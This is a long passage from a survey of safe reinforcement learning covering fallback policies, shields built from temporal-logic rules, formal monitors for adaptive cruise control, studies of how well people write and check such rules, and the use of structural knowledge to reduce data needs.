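The cost penalty keeps the agent safe, but on its own it would discourage exploration, so the other two adjustments encourage the agent to try actions it has little data on. The penalty is also large enough to cover the error that the favourable probabilities introduce. A policy that passes the test is therefore very likely to be safe under the true probabilities too.

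In the first episodes, the penalties can be so large that no policy, not even the fallback, meets the limit. DOPE therefore runs only the fallback policy until the penalties on its usual path fall below the slack. The length of this phase grows with 1/slack², and the bound on regret grows with 1/slack. If an expert offers a fallback policy with a slack of 0.01 instead of 0.04, the phase becomes 16 times as long and the regret bound four times as high. Over K episodes, regret grows roughly with √K.

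The expert also has to know the slack, and estimating it takes data. If the thermostat fails on 6% of days, an engineer needs about 140 days of records to bring two standard errors down to the slack of 0.04. If it fails on 9% of days, the slack is only 0.01, and the same check takes about 3,300 days of records, or nine years.

Bura and colleagues tested DOPE on small simulated problems. In one, a device streams media and must avoid running out of data, but may use the fast connection for only half of the ten time steps on average. OptCMDP, an algorithm with optimism but no pessimism, significantly exceeded the limit during learning. DOPE and OptPessLP both stayed within it. However, OptPessLP, which is optimistic about reward but not about the transition probabilities, ran the fallback policy for so long that it had much higher regret than DOPE.

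Regret varied only moderately with the choice of fallback policy. But Bura and colleagues computed these policies by solving the same problem with a stricter limit (a fifth of the real one in the main comparison), which an engineer could do only if they already knew the dynamics.

### How much extra data does safety take?

Sometimes the designers don't yet know which reward they will want. In reward-free reinforcement learning, the agent first explores without a reward, then has to produce a good policy for whatever reward it is given. This seems to conflict with safety, because the agent has to learn about every part of the environment that could matter.

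Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, resolve the conflict with a fallback policy and known slack. Their agent runs only the fallback policy until it can predict that policy's cost accurately enough. After that, it runs the policy it is most uncertain about among those whose estimated cost plus uncertainty is within the limit. It stops when this largest uncertainty is small.

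The agent can learn about unsafe policies this way because of the mixing described above. A policy too risky to run every day becomes safe if the agent runs it on 28.6% of days and the thermostat on the rest. The mixture visits the same states as the risky policy but takes 3.5 times as many days to collect the same amount of data about them. A model that is accurate for all safe policies, including such mixtures, cannot be badly wrong about the unsafe ones.

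Without a safety constraint, the best known method needs on the order of HS²A/ε² episodes, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps per episode and ε the permitted shortfall in reward. If only the exploration has to be safe, Huang, Yang and Liang's bound is

(HS²A / Δ²) · (1/ε² + 1/κ²)

Here κ is the slack, and Δ is the gap between the limit and the lowest cost any policy can achieve. The slack matters little if ε is small. For example, with κ = 0.04 and ε = 0.01, the second term adds about 6% to the first.

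However, the title's "nearly no additional" holds only if Δ is treated as a constant. In the thermostat example, Δ can be at most 0.10, so dividing by Δ² multiplies the bound by at least 100. This is an upper bound, so the actual increase may be much smaller. The safety requirement doesn't change how the bound depends on S, A, H and ε, so the extra factor doesn't grow with the size of the environment or the required accuracy.

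### SOOPER: deciding at every step

Both methods choose a policy at the start of an episode and keep it to the end. SOOPER, which Wendl and colleagues published in January 2026, can return to the fallback policy mid-episode. It works in continuous environments. Like ActSafe, it learns a model of the dynamics, in practice with several neural networks.

Before each action, SOOPER adds up the cost so far in the episode and a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes the proposed action now and follows the fallback policy afterwards. If the total is below the limit, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy acts. The pessimistic estimate is the cost that the average model predicts, plus a penalty for uncertainty along the way, so SOOPER never has to search for the worst plausible model. For a limit of 10, and ignoring the discount that SOOPER applies to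 later costs, the test could go as follows:

| Situation | Cost so far | Predicted further cost | Penalty for uncertainty | Total | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in an episode | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 | New policy |
| Some steps later | 5 | 3.5 | 2 | 10.5 | Fallback policy |
| The same point, many episodes later | 5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 9 | New policy |

*Failure-Aware RL* (2026) uses a similar switch for robots that handle objects. It predicts the cost of only the next few steps and hands control to a recovery policy when that prediction exceeds a threshold.

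The agent must also learn to do without the fallback policy. SOOPER trains the new policy inside the learned model, where mistakes do no harm, and ends a simulated run when the fallback policy would take over. The final reward of that run is a cautious estimate of what the fallback policy would still have earned. The new policy therefore learns to avoid a handover if it can safely earn more without one. An earlier method, SAILR, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), gives a fixed reward of −1 at a handover, however well the fallback policy would have done.

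SOOPER explores by adding a bonus for uncertainty to the reward. ActSafe, by contrast, first explores without any regard to reward, so its performance can be arbitrarily poor during that phase. With a single objective for exploration and reward, Wendl and colleagues can prove a bound on the regret over all episodes. After N episodes, it is of the order of

Γ^(7/2) · √N

where Γ measures how much the agent can still learn about the dynamics from its data. For very smooth dynamics, Γ grows slowly enough for the average shortfall per episode to approach zero. The reasoning is that the best safe policy is in fact safe, so as the model becomes more certain, the test interrupts that policy less and less. With high probability, the expected cost also stays within the limit in every episode.

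Both guarantees require known Lipschitz constants, a known bound on the RKHS norm of the dynamics and a suitable fallback policy. The experiments, like those for SBSRL, use neural networks that come with no such norm bound.

### Did SOOPER stay safe in practice?

Wendl and colleagues trained fallback policies in simulations with altered dynamics, then let SOOPER continue learning in the correct simulation. For the race car, the altered simulation left out the forces between tyres and road. SOOPER kept its average cost within the limit throughout learning in all five tasks, and earned at least about as much reward as any other method that also stayed within the limit. The comparison included SAILR and two standard methods for constrained problems, all starting from the same fallback policies. SOOPER also stayed within the limit on a task with only small greyscale camera images as input, and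 on a navigation task where the fallback policy was learned from two million recorded steps.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Starting from a policy trained in a simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout learning, on average over five repetitions. In a second test, the fallback policy came from 25,000 recorded steps (about ten minutes) of real driving, and SOOPER again improved on it safely. As in the SBSRL experiments, a gentle bump added much less to the cost than a crash.

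Further simulations show which parts of the method matter:

- When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings from the simulated training, the agent no longer learned to avoid handovers, and its costs remained high.
- Three fallback policies with different degrees of caution all led to the same final performance.
- Random disturbances of up to an eighth of the full range of each action did not push the cost over the limit, although the fallback policies had been trained without them.

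### Where do fallback policies come from?

| Source | How it becomes a fallback policy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Existing controller | It runs unchanged | Its record covers only the situations it usually meets |
| Simulator | An algorithm trains a cautious policy on many variants of the simulation | The real machine may differ from all the variants |
| Recorded data | An algorithm trains a policy with a penalty for leaving familiar situations | Somebody had to collect the data safely |
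| Demonstrations | The learner copies the demonstrator | Small copying errors lead to situations that no demonstration covers |

An existing controller is usually the easiest policy to defend as safe. Huang, Yang and Liang point out that many engineering systems already use solutions that operators have verified as safe, such as the rules of a self-driving car or the settings that experts choose for a mobile network.

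A controller that is only safe gives the learner little guidance. In one of Wendl and colleagues' experiments, a simulated robot had to find a goal half as large as before. A hand-written policy that only braked kept the robot safe, but the robot learned more slowly than with a fallback policy that had been trained on the larger goal and already headed in roughly the right direction. Robots that learned the task from scratch failed to master it within 200 episodes with either policy.

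Simulators and recorded data can supply such guidance. For their simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues randomly varied physical properties such as the length of a pole, and added to the cost wherever the variants produced different next states. Collecting recorded data can itself require a fallback policy. The researchers collected the 25,000 steps of real driving with the fallback policy trained in the simulator, then used that data to train the next one.

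Copying a demonstrator can fail badly. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, recorded 100 episodes of an automatic controller that kept a simulated helicopter hovering in the wind. They stored 600,000 pairs of states and actions, and let a learner copy the action from the most similar stored state. The helicopter kept crashing. Each copied action was slightly off, and the errors added up until the helicopter was in a state unlike any of the stored ones.

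Their own method lets the controller, which they call the teacher, take over in such states. The learner counts a state as known if it lies within a fixed distance of a stored state. In a known state, the learner copies the stored action. In an unknown state, the teacher acts and the learner stores the result. With this method, the learner could hover without crashing using a memory limited to about 50,000 pairs.

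To improve on the teacher, the learner adds small random changes to its actions and keeps those that work better. The risk depends on the size of the changes. In the helicopter task, small and medium changes caused no crashes over 5,000 episodes, but performance remained poor. Larger changes produced a nearly optimal policy but caused some crashes. In a task that involved balancing a pole on a cart, about half of the failures at the setting García and Fernández classed as high risk came in the first third of the trials.

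### Demonstrations as evidence about the objective

A demonstration also contains information about what the expert values. *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) uses this information to deal with an unknown reward. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the types of terrain a robot crosses, and that the expert's policy is within ε of the best possible under the true weights. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case reward over all the weights consistent with the demonstration.

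In an example from Huang, Wu and colleagues, an expert takes the upper of two routes. The lower route earns 90 under both of two sets of weights, while the upper earns 100 under one set and 70 under the other. If the expert may be up to 25 points short of the best, both sets are consistent with the choice. An agent that must do at least as well as the expert under both sets has to take the upper route, which could earn only 70. Huang, Wu and colleagues' agent takes the lower route, which earns 90 under either set.

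To find such policies in larger problems, the algorithm alternates between computing a good policy for the weights chosen so far and picking the consistent weights that are worst for the policies chosen so far. Small random changes in both steps keep the policies and weights from cycling, and the average of all the policies approaches the policy with the best worst-case performance.

In one test, the expert crossed a small grid with four types of terrain, and the agent then had to cross a larger grid that also contained a fifth type. The agent avoided the fifth type completely. In another test, the agent had to balance a pole on a cart that could roll past a blue block and a yellow block. The first expert avoided the blue block and had never seen the yellow one, so the agent avoided both. When a second expert showed that passing the yellow block was harmless, the agent used more of the track.

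This method addresses a bad objective but does not make learning itself safe. The agent must still compute good policies in its new environment, and it can have accidents if it does so by trial and error. The result also depends on ε. If the expert is worse than assumed, the true weights may lie outside the set, and the agent may pursue something harmful.

### Does a fallback policy assume the problem away?

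Berkenkamp objected that requiring a known backup strategy in every state often amounts to assuming that the problem is already solved. This objection applies most clearly to MASE, an earlier method that Wendl and colleagues criticise for relying on an emergency stop that can, in effect, halt time in any state. A helicopter in the air has no such stop, although a heater comes close to having one.

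The objection is much weaker against DOPE and the method of Huang, Yang and Liang. Their fallback policies run for whole episodes from a fixed starting state, so they only need to be safe from there. A timid driver who reliably gets from home to work would qualify, even if they could not recover from a skid at high speed. An agent given this timid policy would still have to learn to drive well. The drawback of these methods is that the agent cannot switch to the fallback policy halfway through an episode that is going wrong.

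García and Fernández's method needs a teacher's help in unfamiliar states, but they concede that the teacher cannot demonstrate the correct action in every state. They require only that the teacher's actions be safer than random ones. The crashes at higher levels of risk are what one would expect from Berkenkamp's objection.

SOOPER lies between these cases. It switches to the fallback policy in the middle of an episode, but first predicts whether that policy could stay safe from there. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) argues for similar checks at run time, because proving in advance that a backup policy is safe everywhere can take too much computation when a system has many state variables. Such a check replaces the assumption that the fallback policy works everywhere with the assumption that the model correctly predicts where the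 policy works. An expert who supplies a fallback policy for SOOPER therefore still has to vouch for the model's uncertainty estimates.

Wendl and colleagues' theorems also assume that, from every state, the fallback policy's expected further cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy. This is a strong requirement for a policy trained in a simulator, because the training may never have reached most of those states. Without it, the test could permanently rule out a good route. For example, if the best route leads over a narrow bridge that a skilled driver can cross but the fallback policy cannot, SOOPER will keep the agent off the bridge, however much data it collects.

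A fallback policy that fails in the states where the agent needs it can do more harm than none. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reports that a simulated two-legged walker with poor recovery controllers had about three times as many falls as one trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and no recovery controller. The poor controllers also ruined the learning of the task. The paper recommends measuring how often a recovery controller prevents a fall, and rejecting weak ones, before training begins.

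## Can an expert write down the safety rules correctly?

A fallback policy gives the agent one safe way to behave, whereas a safety rule forbids some behaviour and allows everything else. A rule can be easier to state than a policy. A driving instructor can say "never jump a red light" without being able to write down a complete policy for driving. But a machine can enforce a rule only if somebody has written it in a formal language, and for most rules the machine must also work out in time which actions would lead to a violation.

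### From a sentence to a formula

Researchers often write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes sequences of steps. Its building blocks are statements that are true or false at each step, such as "hot" for "the heater is blowing hot air". The signs ¬, ∧ and → stand for "not", "and" and "if ... then". Four operators add time:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G p | p holds now and at every later step |
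| F p | p holds now or at some later step |
| X p | p holds at the next step |
| p U q | q holds now or later, and p holds at every step until then |

One of the simplest rules, from *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is G ¬collide, which means that the agent never collides. The heater rule "never blow hot air for more than three steps in a row" takes slightly more work:

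G((hot ∧ X hot ∧ XX hot) → XXX ¬hot)

The heater must not blow hot air for more than three steps in a row.

This is a safety specification, meaning that any violation shows up after a finite number of steps. Four hot steps in a row break the rule, whatever happens later. "The room must eventually reach 20 °C" is not a safety specification, because a cold room might still warm up tomorrow. Software can turn any safety specification in LTL into an automaton, a small machine that tracks what matters about the past. For the heater rule, the automaton only has to count consecutive hot steps.

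### How a shield looks ahead

Some actions break no rule themselves but make a later violation unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) deals with this by computing a shield before learning begins. This requires the specification and an abstraction, a coarse model of what the environment can do.

Suppose a robot moves around a grid of six squares, one of which is a pit. At each step it can stay where it is or try to move to a neighbouring square. The rule is that it must never enter the pit.

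| A: floor | B: ice | C: slope |
|---|---|---|
| D: floor | E: floor | F: pit |

On the ice at B, the robot may slide to C whatever it tries to do. From C it always slides into the pit. The computation works backwards from the violation:

1. Remove F, because the rule is broken there.
2. Remove C, because every action there leads to F.
3. Remove B, because every action there may lead to C.
4. Check A, D and E. Each has an action that is certain to end on one of these three squares, so the computation stops.

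From A, D and E, the robot can keep the rule forever. The shield allows only actions that are certain to end on one of those three, so it blocks moves from A to B and from E to B or F. Blocking only steps into the pit would let the robot walk from A onto the ice, where no later action could guarantee its safety.

Alshiekh and colleagues treat this computation as a game against an environment that may always choose the worst outcome the abstraction allows. If the rule depends on the past, as the heater rule does, the game must also track the automaton's state. Their example is a water tank that holds up to 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states.

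The finished shield does not let the valve open when the tank contains more than 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres, so a tank holding 93 would stay safe at 99, but one holding 94 could reach the limit. The valve must also stay open until the tank holds 4 litres, because once it is closed, the tank could lose up to 3 litres before it can be reopened. The expert did not have to work out either threshold, because neither appears in the rule.

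A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace the agent's chosen action if that action is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible, meaning that a shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, the action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards.

The shields were tested in grid worlds, a simulated car, the submarine game *Seaquest* and a water tank. Computing a shield took at most two seconds where the time was reported. The car trained without a shield was still crashing into walls at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed. Shielded agents also tended to learn faster in the grid, car and tank experiments, partly because they wasted less time on bad actions. In *Seaquest*, the shield enforced two rules about when to surface and made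 no difference to the score. A shield that replaces actions has to stay in place after training, since the agent may never have learned to avoid the actions the shield replaces.

### How much of the dynamics must the designer know?

The abstraction doesn't have to include probabilities. In the six-square grid, the shield is the same whether the robot slips on 1% or 90% of its visits to the ice. The designer of the water tank's shield also doesn't need to know how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which the agent has to learn.

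But the abstraction, like any problem class, must include everything that can really happen. If it also includes things that can't happen, the shield is only more restrictive than necessary. For example, if the designer allows for an inflow of 3 litres per second when the true maximum is 2, the shield keeps the valve closed above 90 litres instead of 93. If the abstraction leaves out something that can happen, the shield may allow unsafe actions. If the designer assumes a maximum of 2 litres per second and the pump can deliver 3, opening the valve at 93 litres can take the tank to 102.

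The shield may even stop working altogether after such an error. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction, so an observation that contradicts the abstraction counts as a win for the agent, and the shield permits every action from then on. They say the main drawback of their method is that it needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe, and argue that this need is unavoidable if the safe actions depend on the state.

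Rules that concern only the agent's own actions are an exception. Counting hot steps requires no knowledge of how the room warms up. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) proves that a supervisor, which does much the same job as a shield, can enforce such rules without a model of the environment. One of its examples is a wheeled robot with a motor fault that must not turn right twice in a row.

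Chen is mainly concerned with whether the agent can still learn the best policy. The usual guarantees require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, and a rule that always blocks an action in some state prevents this. A rule about sequences, however, may block an action on one visit to a state and allow it on another.

He illustrates this on a 4 × 4 grid in which the agent starts at the top left and must reach the bottom right. Suppose it may not move right twice in succession. If it moves right into the second square of the top row, it can't move right again. If it gets there by going down, right and up, it can. Every action remains possible along some route, so the agent can still find the best policy for the original problem.

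If the agent may move right only immediately after moving down, it can never move right in the top row, because no downward move ends there, and the guarantee is lost. Checking for this in advance requires a deterministic environment and a complete map of it, although enforcing the rule requires no map. The agent also learns the best policy for the problem without the rule, so it may break the rule if someone removes the supervisor.

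### Turning a proof into a monitor

Cars and trains don't move between a few squares, and a designer who divides their positions and speeds into a finite number of states may lose accuracy or end up with too many states. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, instead start from equations of motion and a computer-checked proof. The statement they prove has the form

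init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe

If the system starts in a state that satisfies "init", every state it reaches satisfies "safe", however often it repeats a control decision (ctrl) followed by physical motion (plant). According to *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), the engineer behind such a result contributes a model of the dynamics, a control program, the safety specification and the proof.

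The proof relies on an invariant, a condition that describes an invariant set of safe states. In Fulton and Platzer's example, a car with adaptive cruise control follows another car and must not hit it. If the follower is approaching the leader at v metres per second and can reduce this closing speed by A metres per second every second, it needs v²/(2A) metres to stop closing in. The invariant is that the gap is at least this large. For v = 10 and A = 5, that is 10 metres.

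The control program lets the car speed up only if the invariant will still hold at the next decision. If the car increases its closing speed from 10 to 12 m/s over one second, it closes 11 metres of the gap and then needs another 14.4 metres to stop closing in, so it may speed up only if the gap is at least 25.4 metres. With a gap of 20 metres, it has to brake.

The ModelPlex software turns the proved statement into two monitors. The controller monitor checks whether the control program would allow an action. The model monitor checks whether the car's observed motion fits the equations. Fulton and Platzer prove that a learner restricted to the allowed actions stays safe as long as the model is accurate. When the model monitor detects a mismatch, the proof no longer applies, and their algorithm lets the learner try any action.

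Policies were trained with and without the monitors for 100,000 steps, and each was then tested from 12,848 starting situations. In a second experiment, a random jolt that the model did not include moved the cars two units closer together with a probability of 5%.

| Training | Crashes | Loses the leader | Follows steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Accurate model, no monitors | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
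| Random jolts, monitors | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Random jolts, no monitors | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitors prevented all crashes when the model was accurate and nearly all when it was slightly wrong, but the car still fell too far behind in 96% of the situations. The safety rule only requires a gap, so a car that always brakes satisfies it. The proof therefore covers only crashes, and the learning algorithm still has to make the car useful.

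*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that these monitors work on a symbolic state, meaning named quantities such as distance and speed. A robot with only a camera would first have to extract these quantities from its images. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extends the monitoring approach to several candidate models.

More recent work tries to make rules and proofs less rigid by adding parameters, as in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025). *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) builds directly on Fulton and Platzer. In its example, a train can brake or accelerate, and the monitor lets it accelerate only if a test in the control program succeeds. The paper also shows that software can extract a fallback policy from a suitable proof, so the expert does not have to supply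 one separately.

### Simpler rules with weaker guarantees

An expert who can't provide an abstraction or a proof can still write rules about what is visible in the current state. *Don't do it* (Nikonova, Xue and Renz, 2022) uses handwritten rules of this kind for five simple video games. In a road-crossing game, one rule forbids the agent to move up if a car is close and directly above it. The algorithm checks each action against the rules and replaces a forbidden action with a randomly chosen safe one. If no action is safe, it picks any action.

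The rules reduced deaths or collisions in all five games, and agents also scored higher. When the rules applied throughout training, the best score rose from 27.3 to 30.5 in *Freeway* and from 2,780 to 3,820 in *Ms. Pac-Man*. However, the agents still died, because the rules check only one step ahead. A ghost can trap Ms. Pac-Man in a corridor after a series of moves that were each safe when she made them. Nikonova and colleagues suggest that avoiding such deaths completely may require a model. They also call writing the rules "cumbersome", even for games this simple. In a small experiment they ran, the agent learned a rule that worked about as well as the handwritten ones, but it needed examples of unsafe states to learn it.

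Some safeguards penalize the agent instead of blocking its actions. In *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024), the expert supplies labels such as "lava" and "wood" and a small automaton that tracks them. The labels can be uncertain, as when a self-driving car detects a pedestrian with 90% confidence. The agent receives a penalty when the automaton enters a state from which the agent can no longer satisfy the rule.

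The expert also has to arrange the rules from simple to complicated. In a grid world modelled on *Minecraft*, the agent first learns to avoid lava and monsters altogether. A later rule permits contact with lava once the agent has taken wood to a workbench, where it could build a bridge. Agents trained in this order broke the final rule less often than agents trained only on the final rule, and they earned about as much reward as ordinary learners. In *ViZDoom*, a first-person shooter, the method had the fewest violations of the four methods Omi and colleagues compared.

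They also used it to train the language model GPT-2 to correct security queries for program code. The model achieved no meaningful reward when it received only the most complicated instructions from the start. None of these experiments required a model of the dynamics, but the agents had to break rules to incur the penalties. The method therefore suits simulations and text better than machines that must not fail during training.

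### Do people write the rules they mean?

All these methods enforce the rule as the expert wrote it, even if it is wrong. If the expert omits the G at the front of the heater formula, the rule covers only the first four steps. A shield would enforce the rule for those four steps and then allow hot air without limit.

Such mistakes are common even among people who have studied temporal logic. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the research for *Little Tricky Logic* after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake while explaining LTL, and neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience noticed.

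The study had four rounds of tests. In 2020, 90 students on a university logic course wrote and answered questions, and the later rounds built on the most revealing ones. The participants in those rounds were 57 students in 2021, 29 researchers, mostly from formal methods, who already knew some linear temporal logic (LTL), and 11 students in 2022 who explained their reasoning aloud. They had to translate English sentences into formulas and formulas into English, and judge whether a given sequence of states satisfied a formula. The sentences were short and were about coloured lights or a toy locomotive.

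| Task | Students, 2021 | Researchers, 2021 | Students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a formula: wrong answers | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Reading a formula: wrong answers | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Judging a sequence: answers that revealed a misconception | 12% | 3% | 14% |

Writing was the hardest task, and an expert has to do it to supply a rule. The most frequent mistake was leaving out an "always", as in the heater example. In every round, at least one answer to each writing question contained this mistake.

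Another mistake concerned the sentence "the red light is on in exactly one state". Several participants, including researchers, wrote something like

F(red ∧ X G ¬red)

This requires red to be on at some step and off forever afterwards. But the light could flash ten times before that, because F can refer to the last flash. A correct formula is

¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red)

About half of the 2021 students and nine of the eleven in 2022 also overlooked that "p U q" ("p until q") is true only if q eventually happens. An expert who writes "¬open U code" to keep a door closed until someone enters a code is therefore also requiring that someone eventually enter the code, which no shield can guarantee.

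The participants had no software to test their formulas, and the questions had no practical context, so Greenman and colleagues do not treat the error rates as those of working engineers. But real specifications are usually longer than one sentence.

### Can trained readers find a bad rule?

A second expert might catch the first one's mistakes. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well people can check a finished rule. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, which is related to LTL and can also express measured quantities and time limits. The 62 participants came from the general public and from research groups in formal methods, and 13 of them counted as familiar with the subject.

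Each participant judged 30 rules for a team in a game of capture the flag on a grid. A rule was valid only if every plan that obeyed it would win the game. Participants said whether each rule was valid, was impossible to obey, or allowed losing plans. They received explanations and practice questions first, and earned money for each correct answer.

On average, participants got 45% of the answers right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Always answering "valid" would have got about 50% right, since half of the 60 rules in the pool were valid. Participants did much better on valid rules than on invalid ones, and when a rule allowed the team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped once they found one winning plan, instead of considering every plan the rule allowed. For a safety rule this is the more dangerous error,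 because it means reviewers approve rules with loopholes.

Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). Trained participants were highly confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, so it was not a useful guide to which rules needed rechecking. Untrained participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice.

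Accuracy did not differ significantly between rules shown as formulas, as indented English text and as decision trees, although participants preferred the text. This suggests that unfamiliar symbols were not the main difficulty. The complexity of the rule had no significant effect either, but the rules in the experiment were fairly simple.

The experiment was probably harder than checking a rule for a familiar machine, because everybody was new to the game and researchers in formal methods rarely check rules by hand. Siu and colleagues do not claim that their figures apply to real robots. They mainly challenge the frequent claim that formal rules are easy for people to interpret. They found 25 papers that made such a claim, and none had tested it on anyone other than the papers' own authors.

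### Rewards are no easier to get right

Designers who want to avoid formal rules can add a penalty for unsafe behaviour to the reward, but they then have to choose its size. If a shortcut saves 2 points and carries a 10% risk of a 10-point penalty, taking it gains 1 point on average, so an agent that learns to maximise reward will take it. A larger penalty prevents this but can make learning harder. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, an unshielded agent with large penalties never earned as much reward as the shielded agent. Nikonova and colleagues found that their agent learned no better with a penalty for collisions than without one.

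Points for good behaviour can go wrong too. Omi and colleagues warn that an agent maximising its reward may discover dangerous behaviour that the designer did not anticipate. Learning algorithms maximise total points, so numbers that look plausible individually can still describe the wrong task. For example, if a designer gives a robot 1 point for every step it spends near its goal and 10 points for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, a robot with 100 steps available will earn far more by waiting just outside the goal than by going straight in.

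### What helps people write better rules?

Some errors come from the language itself, and its designers can remove them by changing it. The students in 2021 used a version of LTL in which the operator X was written "after". In English, "after" connects two events, so some students wrote formulas like "red after not red". The software accepted these because it silently inserted an "and" wherever there was a space. After Greenman and colleagues reported the problem, the board responsible for the modelling language Alloy agreed to insert "and" only at line breaks, so that such formulas produce error messages. Greenman and colleagues also renamed the operator "next_state" for the 2022 students, and their data suggest this helped.

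They propose more operators for things people often try to say, such as "the first time that" and "and then". Other researchers have collected patterns from hundreds of robot mission descriptions, which experts can use as templates. These measures make a rule easier to write, but the results of Siu and colleagues give little reason to expect that better wording alone will help people find loopholes.

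Asking experts to judge examples looks more promising. The participants in *Little Tricky Logic* made far fewer mistakes when they judged a single sequence than when they wrote a formula. A tool could therefore generate sequences that the expert's formula allows and ask the expert whether each one is acceptable. For the heater formula without its G, one such sequence has hot air in steps 5 to 8, which an expert would easily recognise as a violation of the intended rule. Siu and colleagues recommend showing example runs next to each rule and asking people to pick the valid rule out of several, since people who see only one rule tend to approve it.

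Training that resembles the job may also help. Siu and colleagues point out that formal methods courses teach people to construct rules, whereas auditors and lawyers practise finding ways around them. Greenman and colleagues cite research showing that explanations alone rarely remove misconceptions, and offer their questions as exercises.

Automated checks can catch some faults, such as a formula that is true only because the situation it describes never arises. They are less useful when the same misunderstanding affects both the system and its specification. If an engineer misreads U and builds the controller to match that reading, the controller will satisfy the formula and the checker will find no counterexample. The same problem can arise when a language model translates an English rule into a formula and the expert checking the formula misreads it.

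## What is gained by knowing the structure of the problem?

Much of what engineers know about a system is neither a number nor a rule. A caretaker may know that the heating in one room does not affect a room at the far end of the building, without being able to give a single coefficient. Such qualitative knowledge about how a problem is built is called its structure, and it comes in four main forms:

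| Form | What an expert might say | What a learning algorithm does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | Room 2 affects room 1, but room 3 doesn't | Learns a small table for each room instead of one for the whole building |
| Analogies | These two ropes behave alike | Uses data about one to predict the other |
| Symmetries | If you mirror the robot and its surroundings, the best action is mirrored too | Treats both situations as one |
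| Conservation laws | A pendulum doesn't gain energy by itself | Considers only models that obey the law |

### Which variables affect which

A system with ten on/off variables has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. A complete table for one action lists the probability of every next state from every current state, with one row per current state. The probabilities in each row add up to 1, so each row has 1,023 free numbers and the table has 1,024 × 1,023 = 1,047,552 free numbers.

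*Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis (Simão, 2023), uses two common assumptions that shrink this table. The first is that, given the current state and action, each variable changes independently of the others. The agent then needs only the probability that each variable will be on, which takes 10 × 1,024 = 10,240 numbers. The second is that each variable depends on only a few variables, called its parents. If each variable has three parents, their values can combine in 2³ = 8 ways, so the action takes 10 × 8 = 80 numbers. An expert can supply both assumptions without knowing any of these probabilities.

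Simão gives the example of three rooms in a row. The next temperature of room 1 depends on the temperatures of rooms 1 and 2 but not on that of room 3, because rooms 1 and 3 share no wall. If temperature is measured in ten levels, an agent that ignores this has to learn about room 1 in 1,000 combinations of temperatures, while an agent that knows it has to learn about only 100 and has on average ten times as much data about each. Statistical uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so the second agent's estimates are about three times as precise.

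Simão measured the benefit for an algorithm that had to improve an existing policy using only recorded data. The algorithm was safe in the sense that, with high probability, the new policy would not be much worse than the old one. In a simulated stock-trading task, it found the best policy from about 50 recorded runs when it used the dependencies, and from 10,000 when it did not.

In another task, a network of eight computers, the old policy always took the same action in the same state. Algorithms that were not given the problem's structure could not improve on this policy, because the data showed only one action for each state. Algorithms that used the structure could, because they predicted the effect of an untried action from other states in which the relevant computers were in the same condition.

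Simão warns that an expert may not be able to give the exact dependencies when there are many variables, so he also tested algorithms that learn them from the data and need only an upper limit on the number of parents. In the trading task, the better of two such algorithms needed about 200 runs. In a small taxi task, learning the dependencies worked slightly less well than ignoring them.

If an expert lists a parent that has no effect, the agent needs more data, but more data won't correct the error caused by leaving out a real parent. Suppose a heater setting overheats room 1 half the time when room 3 is hot, and never otherwise. If room 3 was hot in 2% of the records, an agent that ignores room 3 will estimate the risk at 1%, with the same confidence, even when room 3 is hot and the risk is 50%.

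Dependencies learned from data may also not be causal. Two rooms may warm up together because the sun shines on both. If nobody recorded the sunshine, the temperature of the first room helps to predict that of the second, and an algorithm may list it as a parent. The prediction fails when the agent heats the first room itself. A caretaker who knows the building would know that the first room does not warm the second.

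### AlwaysSafe: knowing only what matters for safety

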